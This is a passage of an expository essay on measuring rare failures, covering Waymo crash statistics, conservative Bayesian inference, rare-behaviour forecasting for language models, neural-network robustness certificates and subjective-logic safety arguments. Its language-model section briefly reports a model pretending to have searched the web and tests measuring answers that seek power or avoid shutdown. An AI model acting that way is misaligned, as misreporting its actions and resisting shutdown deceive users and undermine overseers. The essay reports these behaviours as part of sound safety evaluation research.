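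The large reduction in serious crashes makes a reduction in deaths likely, but this assumes that a serious crash involving a Waymo is about as likely to kill someone as one involving a human driver. Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The strength of this evidence depends on how realistic the simulation was.

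### Errors in the human comparison

The correction for unreported crashes has no uncertainty interval of its own. Without the correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74%. Kalra and Paddock used an older federal estimate that people fail to report 25% of injuries, which would make the reduction 80%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so if people fail to report some of those too, the reductions in the table for those outcomes are too small.

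Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends heavily on which city's human drivers it is compared with. Waymo's own rate of injury crashes varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles between cities, but the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Most of the difference between Waymo's 71% reduction in Phoenix and its 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore comes from the difference in human crash rates. If Waymo had used the human rate in Phoenix as the benchmark everywhere, its overall reduction would be about 65%.

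In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman criticises comparing driving in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones. Waymo adjusts for location, which answers part of this objection, but it lacks the data to adjust for time of day, and human crash rates are higher late at night. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference.

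Another possible bias is that a driverless taxi sometimes travels with nobody inside to be hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is also 82%.

Several of these errors could change the exact percentage, but the estimated human injury rate would have to be 5.6 times too high for Waymo's cars to be no safer than average. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. They did worse than human drivers in only one of the four cities studied, Austin. The study probably had few miles there, because Waymo did not open its Austin service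 to the public until 2025. In Waymo's own data, which now include 21 million miles in Austin, injury crashes there are 84% below the human rate.

### Software updates and new conditions

Waymo pools the miles from every version of its software into a total of 271.3 million, because dividing them between versions would leave too few crashes to compare. The result is an average weighted toward recent versions, because the fleet has grown.

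A dangerous update might not show up in this average. By Waymo's account, the fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week when its total reached 170 million. At the long-run rate, 4 million miles would bring an average of 2.7 injury crashes. If an update doubled the rate, the company would expect 5.4 in the first week. An alarm that went off at seven or more would catch the doubling only 30% of the time, and lowering the threshold would cause more false alarms. The pooled figure would hardly change, because three extra crashes are less than 2% of 183. Waymo relies on other tests to approve each new version and uses the road data as a later check on those tests.

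The record also provides little evidence about how the cars would perform in conditions they have not met. The cities in the analysis get almost no snow, and the analysis leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. For example, if several driverless cars entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction but did not hit anything, the analysis would not include the incident.

Such an incident would not affect the 82% figure, which counts only crashes, even if the analysis included freeways. The incident would also cast doubt on the assumption that failures are independent. Unlike thousands of human drivers, who make different mistakes, cars with the same software can all make the same mistake in the same unfamiliar situation. The Poisson intervals do not allow for such clusters of failures, so they could be too narrow for a new kind of road.

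### Conservative Bayesian inference

Road testing is rarely the only evidence about a car's safety. Engineers may also have checked its design, tested it in simulation, and added a simple backup system that stops it safely when the main software fails. Bayesian inference can combine such evidence with the miles driven, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which strongly affects the answer when there are few or no deaths.

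Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Bev Littlewood and colleagues developed a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend. A theorem then identifies the prior consistent with those beliefs that leaves the least confidence in the system after the test.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to RAND's problem. Before road testing begins, their assessor is 90% confident that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor is also certain that the rate is at least one death per 10¹⁵ miles, because even a car with perfect software can have a tyre burst.

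Call the human rate p, the hundred-times-lower target ε, and the confidence in reaching the target θ. If the car drives n miles without a death, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. Putting the bad case any higher would help the car, because death-free miles would rule it out sooner. The confidence that the car is no worse than a human driver is then

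θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

At 90% confidence, the odds that the car is good enough start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Death-free driving multiplies the odds by about e^(n(p−ε)), so

n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε) = 0.747/(1.079 × 10⁻⁸) = 69 million miles.

This is a quarter of RAND's figure. Other starting beliefs give very different answers.

| Confidence before road testing that the car meets the target | Death-free miles needed |
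|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows why a critic might object to the method. Under this method, someone who is already 95% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs no road test, and a manufacturer has an incentive to claim that confidence.

Zhao and colleagues reply that the alternatives also depend on prior beliefs, but less visibly. An assessor who picks a convenient curve as a prior makes a claim about every possible death rate, mostly without evidence. Their method limits the assumptions to a few numbers that a regulator can question. They suggest basing θ on similar systems that passed the same checks, using the proportion that turned out to have no dangerous faults.

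This is a good reason to prefer the method to an arbitrary prior, but it does not justify the 90%. Nuclear protection systems, an earlier use of the method, have a longer track record than driverless cars. An assessor without such a record could report the whole table, so readers can see how much prior confidence the conclusion requires.

The method also becomes much stricter after a death. The worst prior then puts the 90% probability on the lowest possible rate instead of the target. A death would be almost impossible at that rate, so it is strong evidence against it. Showing that the car is no worse than a human driver would take about 1.56 billion miles, compared with 435 million by the standard calculation. Much of this increase depends on the minimum rate set by the belief about burst tyres. If the minimum were one death per 10¹² miles instead of 10¹⁵, the requirement would be about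 920 million miles. Nobody can measure rates that low, so the assessor should check how much the answer changes with the assumed minimum.

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to software updates and new cities. Suppose a car has driven 69 million death-free miles, enough to reach 95% confidence that it meets the target, and the company then updates it. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million death-free miles, and if 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the original car needed. The requirement can be higher because the assessor started with a strong belief that the original car met the target, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

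Driving hundreds of millions of miles before each release would be impractical. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a staged approach by Bishop and colleagues. A company starts with a small fleet and uses conservative Bayesian inference to bound the chance of getting through a limited period without a failure. As safe miles accumulate, the bound improves and the company can expand the fleet. Expanding in stages limits the harm if the early confidence was wrong.

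### Language model behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Developers of language models also need to know about failures that may never occur in a test. If a model produces no harmful outputs in 1,000 trials, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.3%. At a billion queries a day, that would still allow 3 million harmful outputs daily.

One response is to run much larger and more realistic tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had a new model write the next reply. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched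 for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and there were 35.2.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which a larger sample would not fix. Sample size is also a limitation, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

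In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from probabilities. A model that refuses a dangerous request today might comply on the thousandth attempt. For each query, they measure the probability of the unwanted output, which is informative even when the output never appears. Some queries are much more likely than others to produce it, and a larger set of queries will usually include a more dangerous one.

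Let P(n) be the probability that is exceeded by only one query in n. The method converts it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln P(n)). Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, ψ increases linearly with ln n for large n. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The value of −ln P falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two thirds of 6.9. If it shrinks by the same ratio with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, it will be 3.1 for one query in 10,000 and 2.0 for one in 100,000. These values correspond to probabilities of about 5% and 13%.

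To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked the forecasts against much larger sets. In another experiment, they varied the instructions that set up a model as an assistant and measured how often it chose multiple-choice answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An error of 1 in the table means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

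| Forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful output | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries likely to produce a harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, forecast from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a power-seeking or similar answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of instructions that lead to such an answer | 1.05 | 4.1 |

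An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, although 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten. For safety, the direction of an error also matters. The extreme-value method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it tends to err on the side of caution.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking forecasts for billions of queries would cost too much. Their forecasts have no uncertainty intervals, and because each is a line fitted to ten points, it is sensitive to which queries are in the test. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers, but people who want to misuse a model will adapt to its refusals. As with Waymo's move to freeways, a forecast that fits past conditions well may not hold in new ones.

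Researchers can also make rare outputs more common and then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful outputs more often. It then weights each output by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples with no harmful output would only show that the rate is probably below 0.6%.

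*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages. The method keeps the prompts that lead to the longest or most repetitive responses, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of four stages, the estimated probability of the final behaviour is one in 10,000. But a computer generates the prompts from random numbers, and the estimates vary greatly with the model used to generate them. The paper therefore recommends using the results to compare models under the same conditions, not to estimate how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

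## Robustness certificates for image classifiers

A test that samples inputs cannot rule out a failure among the inputs it missed. For some AI systems, a program can instead check every input in a small region at once. The usual example is an image classifier, which takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat". The program checks whether the label stays the same when someone slightly alters the picture. Developers call such results "verified" or "certified", but these words cover quite different guarantees, each of which leaves something uncertain.

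### How formal verification works

A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each a red, green or blue level from 0 to 255. One common version of the property lets every number change by up to 2 levels. That allows far too many altered pictures to test one by one, so a verifier analyses them all together. It calculates, layer by layer, the range that each of the network's internal values could take. This gives a lower bound on the margin, which is the right label's score minus the highest score of any other label. If this bound is above zero, no allowed alteration can change the label.

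Ranges calculated this way can be too wide. Suppose that x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and that the margin is

1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

Each "max" term can reach 1, so combining their ranges gives a lower bound of −0.5, which proves nothing. But the two terms cannot both be 1 for the same x. If the verifier considers positive and negative x separately, one term is zero in each half, the lower bound is 0.5 in both, and the proof succeeds. The best current verifiers use this splitting, called branch and bound, with tighter ranges than the ones here. The number of cases can double with each split, and a large network has many places to split.

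A verifier also searches for a counterexample, an allowed alteration that changes the label. The international standard on formal methods for neural networks, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), lists three possible outcomes: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. An inconclusive result often just means that the verifier ran out of time.

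### Undecided pictures

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 verifiers on the same problems. One set of problems comes from six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures per classifier. The table gives the results for two of the classifiers, with changes of up to 2 levels allowed.

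| Classifier | Original picture labelled correctly | Proved robust | Undecided | Possible share of robust pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

Developers usually report the "proved" column as certified accuracy, which counts every undecided picture as a failure, so it is a lower bound for these pictures. Leaving out the undecided pictures would raise the wide classifier's figure to 70.4%, but that would be reasonable only if they resembled the decided ones, and they are probably harder.

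The lower bound is less suitable for comparing classifiers. The standard classifier's certified accuracy is 6 points higher than the wide one's, but its actual robustness could be anywhere from 12 points higher to 9 points lower, depending on the undecided pictures. The random error from using 10,000 pictures is only about ±1 point for each classifier, so testing more pictures would not settle the comparison, but more computing time or a better verifier might.

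In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The people who propose problems choose how hard to make them, so this rate does not estimate how often it would succeed on a new classifier. Nearly a third of the problems came from a set about classifying sentences with small networks, and it settled all 1,080 of those. It settled only 38 of the 60 problems drawn from the six image classifiers, but the proposers had deliberately included 18 that it had already failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

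### When verifiers disagree

A verifier is software and can have bugs. It is called sound if every proof it gives is correct. Checking this is difficult because the competition's organisers do not know the right answers to most of the problems. When one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers run the counterexample's altered picture through a reference program. If the label changes, the proof was wrong.

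Numerical tolerances complicate even this check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the limits on alterations, so in principle a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026 the altered picture had to respect the limits exactly. A tool still got its points if the network's outputs missed the required values by no more than 0.0001, but such a counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

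Eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer marked incorrect. The totals include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they can't be used to tell how often a tool "proved" something false. Agate had 955 incorrect answers, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. The single incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN also appears to have been an invalid counterexample, since no other tool settled that problem.

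A false proof goes unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for an incorrect one, so a tool that guessed "proved" would gain points on average if the chance of being refuted was below 1 in 16. One entrant, SobolBox, reports proofs based on sampling and optimisation, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition counted 204 of these proofs as correct.

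The tools differed most strikingly on 200 problems about vision transformers, a more complicated type of image classifier. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. It may have a better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be false. Its proofs are open to doubt because the organisers marked seven of its answers incorrect on another set of 72 image problems. The vision transformer problems cannot settle the question, because their proposers removed most pictures with counterexamples and warn that the set may not expose tools that report false proofs.

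Problems with known answers provide a better check. One set encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, half with a counterexample and half without, and four tools got all 100 right. Another set contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find. Ladner and colleagues also want to eventually require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, and it came second with no incorrect answers. A small, well-tested proof checker would let users rely on such a tool without trusting all of its code.

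### From the proof to the running system

Even a correct proof may not apply to the classifier people use, because verifiers typically prove how the network would behave with exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps affects the result. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Graphics processors may add the same numbers in different orders on different runs.

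*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that rounding in either the verifier or the network could make a guarantee invalid. Many verifiers now allow for their own rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that this is not enough, because a bound on the exact answer may not cover every answer the deployed network can produce. All ten verifier set-ups they tested failed to guarantee the behaviour of deployed networks.

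In an ordinary network, rounding differences are tiny and matter mainly when the margin is close to zero. But a malicious supplier could exploit them, so a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier should not rely on the proof alone. One remedy is to run the classifier in a fixed environment and have the verifier perform the same operations in the same order with the same precision. Another is to use a network that calculates with whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, for which rounding is easier to control.

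The specification can also be wrong. Before 2026, the competition's format for writing properties had no precise grammar, so tools differed slightly in what they accepted. More often, the property is clear but does not match what users need. For example, a property that lets each colour level change by at most 2 excludes many harmless alterations, such as a slight camera movement, which can change levels near an edge by far more. One set of competition problems covers camera movement, but the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

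Stability also doesn't imply correctness, since a classifier that called every picture a cat would pass every stability check. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only pictures the classifier labels correctly, which requires someone to supply the right labels. ISO/IEC also points out that a guarantee for one test picture does not extend to others. The 60.3% certified accuracy can estimate the share of similar new pictures that would be robust, with the usual sampling error, but it cannot guarantee the label of any particular new picture.

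### Randomized smoothing

Formal verification needs access to a network's internal workings, but it can work on large networks. The verification tool α,β-CROWN proved all 18 competition properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties involve changing only a single pixel. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes formal verification as impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons, which is too pessimistic about current tools. Many networks still cannot be formally verified, however, which is one reason for using statistical methods. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed an influential one, randomized smoothing, in 2019.

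The method turns the original classifier into a new, smoothed one. It adds random noise to the picture many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The noise for each colour value comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the leading label has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within a distance of

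R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a fraction p of the area under a bell curve lies. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the colour values.

The formula comes from considering the least robust classifier that is consistent with p. Suppose an attacker moves the picture a distance r in some direction. The leading label loses the most probability if the classifier assigns it to every noisy picture on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to that direction, and the attacker moves towards the boundary. For the leading label to have probability p at the start, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away. After the move, the label's probability is

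Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier with the same p does at least as well.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the assessor estimates it. In one example, the image is 32 × 32, its colour values are rescaled from 0 to 1, and σ = 0.25. The classifier's most common label for a first batch of noisy copies is "cat". The assessor then makes 1,000 fresh copies, because reusing the first batch would favour whichever label happened to do well in it. The classifier labels 990 of the fresh copies "cat". A one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound with a 0.1% error rate puts p at 97.6% or more. Since Φ⁻¹(0.976) is 1.98, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.98 = 0.49.

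A distance of 0.49 allows one colour value to change by 126 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values to change by 2.3 levels each. The certificate therefore covers every alteration in the formal property above, which allowed changes of up to 2 levels. For a 224 × 224 picture, the same distance allows all the values to change by only a third of a level each.

The number of noisy copies limits the radius even if the classifier gives every copy the same label. With n copies and a 0.1% error rate, the best possible lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n).

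| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 1.09 |

Going from 100,000 copies to a million takes ten times the computing and increases the largest radius by only 14%. Using more noise also increases it, but noisier images are harder to label, so p usually falls.

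The 0.1% error rate applies to each picture separately. If an assessor certifies 500 pictures, the expected number of wrong certificates is up to 0.5, and the chance of at least one is up to 39%. A certificate is wrong if p was lower than its bound, in which case the stated radius may be too large. To keep the chance of any error among all 500 below 0.1%, the assessor can divide the error rate by 500. With 100,000 copies, this reduces the largest radius only from 0.95 to 0.91, so it is worth doing when someone will rely on the whole set.

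These certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that certified it but released the original would have no guarantee for its product. The smoothed classifier runs the network many times on each picture, which may be too slow for a car's camera. The vote can also pick the wrong label by chance, especially near the edge of the certified radius, where the leading label may have barely more than half the probability. If the lower bound on p is one half or less, the assessor gets no certificate, but this does not show that a harmful alteration exists.

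### The probability of failure within a region

Levy and Perl propose certifying how often random alterations to an image change the classifier's label, rather than whether any alteration can change it. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the alterations to consider, such as glare or scratches on a lens. An assessor then estimates the failure probability for each picture with RoMA, a four-step method that needs only the classifier's outputs.

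1. Make many randomly altered copies within the agreed limits.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record its highest confidence in any wrong label.
3. Test whether these confidence values follow a bell curve. If they do not, apply a mathematical transformation and test again.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the probability that the confidence in a wrong label exceeds a set threshold.

The last step lets RoMA estimate failure rates much lower than it could observe. Suppose 1,000 altered copies give an average wrong-label confidence of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that 0.50 counts as a failure. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so the bell curve gives a failure probability of about one in a billion. But it is possible that none of the 1,000 copies came near the threshold.

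That estimate could be badly wrong. Suppose one alteration in 10,000, perhaps glare at a particular angle, raises the confidence in a wrong label to 0.90. A sample of 1,000 copies would miss it 90% of the time, and the sampled values could still fit a bell curve perfectly. The true failure rate would be 100,000 times the estimate. The test for a bell curve gives little protection because it checks only the values in the sample. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to a false certificate.

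The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from failure rates much higher than one in a billion. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, its estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%, and it took under 16 minutes where the exact method took hours. In tests of language models with random typing errors, the values often did not fit a bell curve even after transformation, but the estimates were still good. In one case, RoMA estimated 94.44% robustness against a true value of 94.61%. That error of 0.17 points is small compared with a failure rate of about 5%, but it is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

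When the bell curve does not fit, Levy and Perl suggest either counting exhaustively or changing the set of alterations so that it does. A developer who changes the set after seeing the results could keep adjusting it until the classifier passed, so the authority would need to approve the new set and require a test on fresh data.

An extended method, gRoMA, averages the failure rates of many pictures in one category, such as pedestrians. It then adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of independent values between 0 and 1. With n pictures and 99% confidence, the margin is

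√(ln 100 / 2n).

For 1,000 pictures, this margin is 4.8 percentage points, so even an estimated failure rate of zero would only support a limit of 4.8%. For a million pictures, it is 0.15 points. Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours, borrowed from aviation. They note that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size in advance but do not calculate it. A limit of one failure in a billion pictures would require a sample of 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures. The hourly limit could be even stricter, because a camera taking 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 in an hour. Their example includes no measurements, so it does not show that any braking system could meet the limit.

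Counting failures would be more efficient at such low rates. If an assessor drew a new picture and a random alteration each time, 4.6 billion trials without a failure would support an upper limit of one in a billion on the failure rate, with 99% confidence. That is still impractical for most assessors, but it is 500 million times fewer trials than Hoeffding's inequality requires, and it does not rely on a bell curve. A limit of one in 1,000 would take only about 4,600 trials without a failure.

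The gRoMA average also leaves out pictures that the classifier gets wrong before any alteration. A braking system that missed 2% of pedestrians in clear, unaltered pictures could therefore get an excellent score. Averaging can also hide consistent failures on a few pictures. If the classifier fails under every alteration of one picture in 1,000 and never fails on the others, the average failure rate is only 0.1%.

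A regulator could conclude from a valid certificate that random alterations of the agreed kind rarely change a correct label, on average, for pictures like those in the sample. The certificate would not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed set, such as unusual weather. The most useful part of the proposal may be its first stage, in which an authority must publicly state the acceptable failure rate before the test. A regulator could adopt that stage and have assessors count failures instead of fitting a curve.

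### Choosing between the guarantees

Formal verification, statistical assessment and smoothing can give different answers about the same classifier. Suppose that one in a million small alterations of a picture changes its label. A formal verifier could find one of these alterations and report that the classifier is not robust. A statistical assessor that allows up to one label change per 1,000 alterations would pass the classifier. Both results would be correct, and a smoothed version of the classifier might also receive a certificate for the same picture.

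| Method | What a pass guarantees | Inputs covered | Chance of a wrong pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | No allowed alteration changes the label | Every alteration within the limits, for one picture | None from sampling, but bugs, rounding and a wrong specification have no stated probability |
| Randomized smoothing | The smoothed classifier's label does not change | Every alteration within the radius, for one picture | At most the chosen rate, such as 0.1% per picture |
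| gRoMA | The average failure rate is below a limit | Random alterations of correctly labelled pictures like those sampled | The chosen rate, such as 1%, if the bell curve and sampling assumptions hold |

The choice depends mainly on where the alterations come from. An attacker can search for the one alteration in a million that works, so a low average failure rate offers little protection. Dust settles on a lens regardless of the classifier's weaknesses, so rejecting a classifier because it fails on one very unlikely pattern of dust could be a serious false fail.

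## Soft-computing methods applied to a traffic cone detector

Engineers write a safety argument for a driver-assistance system because no single score or certificate can show that it is safe. The argument divides a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with test results, analysis or expert judgement. Some doubts about these claims come from small samples, while others, such as whether the test pictures resemble real roads, are a matter of judgement. Soft-computing methods offer ways to quantify this second kind of doubt.

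*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses the example of a program that finds traffic cones in camera images. A car could use the program to recognise motorway construction sites. In a test, the program found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so its recall, the share of real cones that it found, was 95.66%. Herd and Heinemann, researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, turn this result into a measure of confidence, which they update as the program runs in a simulated car.

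### From counts to an opinion

The method uses subjective logic, a system for reasoning with incomplete evidence that the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed. An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty, which is belief not yet committed either way. With r observations in favour and s against, let N = r + s + W, where W is a prior weight, usually 2. The three parts are

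b = r/N, d = s/N and u = W/N.

With a larger prior weight, it takes more evidence to reduce the uncertainty. For the cone detector, N is 2,334 + 106 + 2 = 2,442, so

b = 2,334/2,442 = 0.9558, d = 106/2,442 = 0.0434, u = 2/2,442 = 0.0008.

An opinion also has a base rate a, usually 0.5, which is the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence. The overall probability is b + au, or 0.9562 here.

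Every opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution with parameters r + aW and s + (1 − a)W. For the cone detector this is Beta(2335, 107), the same posterior that Bayesian statistics gives with a flat prior, so up to this point subjective logic differs from ordinary Bayesian statistics only in notation. The 95% credible interval runs from 94.8% to 96.4%.

Herd and Heinemann use the result as their opinion about a claim in the safety argument concerning the detector's performance. But the probability that such a claim is true depends on what the claim requires, so it is not the same as the share of cones found. By the same Beta distribution, there is a 93% probability that recall is above 95%, but only an 18% probability that it is above 96%. A detector that found 500,000 out of a million cones would get a belief of 0.5, although it would certainly fail both requirements.

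### Doubt about the test data

The uncertainty of 0.0008 reflects only the number of cones. Herd and Heinemann add more to allow for limited knowledge of the dataset's quality, but they do not give the amount. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, use a formula called trust discounting. If t is the assessor's belief that the evidence is trustworthy, the new opinion is

b′ = tb, d′ = td, u′ = 1 − t(b + d).

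With t = 0.9, the cone detector's opinion becomes 0.860, 0.039 and 0.101. Converted back into counts, this is equivalent to about 18 cones, so 10% doubt about the data has the same effect as discarding more than 99% of it.

An assessor could also express the doubt with ordinary probability. For example, they could assign a 90% probability to the test being sound and a 10% probability to it being uninformative, in which case all values of recall from 0% to 100% would be equally likely. This gives the same average as trust discounting but a very different interval.

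| Treatment of the dataset | Average recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt | 95.6% | 94.8% to 96.4% |
| Trust discounting with t = 0.9 | 91.1% | 76% to 99% |
| 10% probability that the test reveals nothing | 91.1% | 25% to 96% |

Neither of the last two intervals is right in general. "90% trust" doesn't specify what the doubt means, and nobody can calculate the doubt's effect without knowing that.

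Herd and Burton tested trust discounting on a classifier that recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. They used the bottom of the interval as a cautious estimate of recall. This estimate was 95.6% after allowing for the sample size and 94% after discounting for calibration, which is how well the classifier's confidence matches its results. They then assumed different values for the share of planned driving conditions that the test pictures covered. The estimate fell to 91% with 99% coverage and to 70% with 90% coverage.

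The paper concludes that single figures tend to overstate performance and that a safety engineer should assume a recall of at most 94%. The calculation contains two errors. The intervals described as 95% match 99% intervals, and the uncertainty in the calibration opinion should be 0.004 instead of 0.0002. These errors roughly cancel, so correcting both still gives about 94%.

The conclusion is reasonable as advice to be cautious, but the experiment does not show that the classifier's actual recall was below 98%. Herd and Burton did not measure recall on new signs, and their intervals also extend above 98%. The discount for calibration is also questionable, because recall is calculated from the classifier's final labels and so already accounts for every missed sign. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further empirical work must check how well the resulting distributions represent statistical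 uncertainty.

### Combining opinions in a safety argument

To get from evidence to a conclusion, an assessor needs an opinion about the evidence and opinions about what follows from it. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, base this step on the law of total probability:

P(conclusion) = P(premise) × P(conclusion if premise true) + P(premise false) × P(conclusion if premise false).

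Suppose there is a 95% probability that the camera is working within its limits, and a 96% probability that the system is then safe. If the camera is outside its limits, a monitor has a 70% chance of switching the system off in time. The overall probability that the system is safe is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 94.7%. Subjective logic does the same calculation with opinions, so uncertainty in the inputs carries through to the result.

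Several claims often support one conclusion. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) choose the calculation according to the role those claims play.

| Role of the supporting claims | Calculation |
|---|---|
| All must be true, such as one claim for each hazard | Conjunction, the equivalent of "and" |
| Any one is enough, such as two alternative safeguards | Disjunction, the equivalent of "or" |
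| Independent evidence for the same claim | Cumulative fusion, which adds the counts behind the opinions |
| Overlapping evidence for the same claim | Averaging fusion, which does not treat repeated evidence as new |

In a small worked example, each step from a premise to a conclusion has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, because each step adds uncertainty. When belief in each piece of evidence is between 0.6 and 0.9, belief in the top claim is 0.74, disbelief is 0.05 and uncertainty is 0.21. The researchers chose these inputs to illustrate the method, so the results do not describe a real system.

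### Confidence during operation

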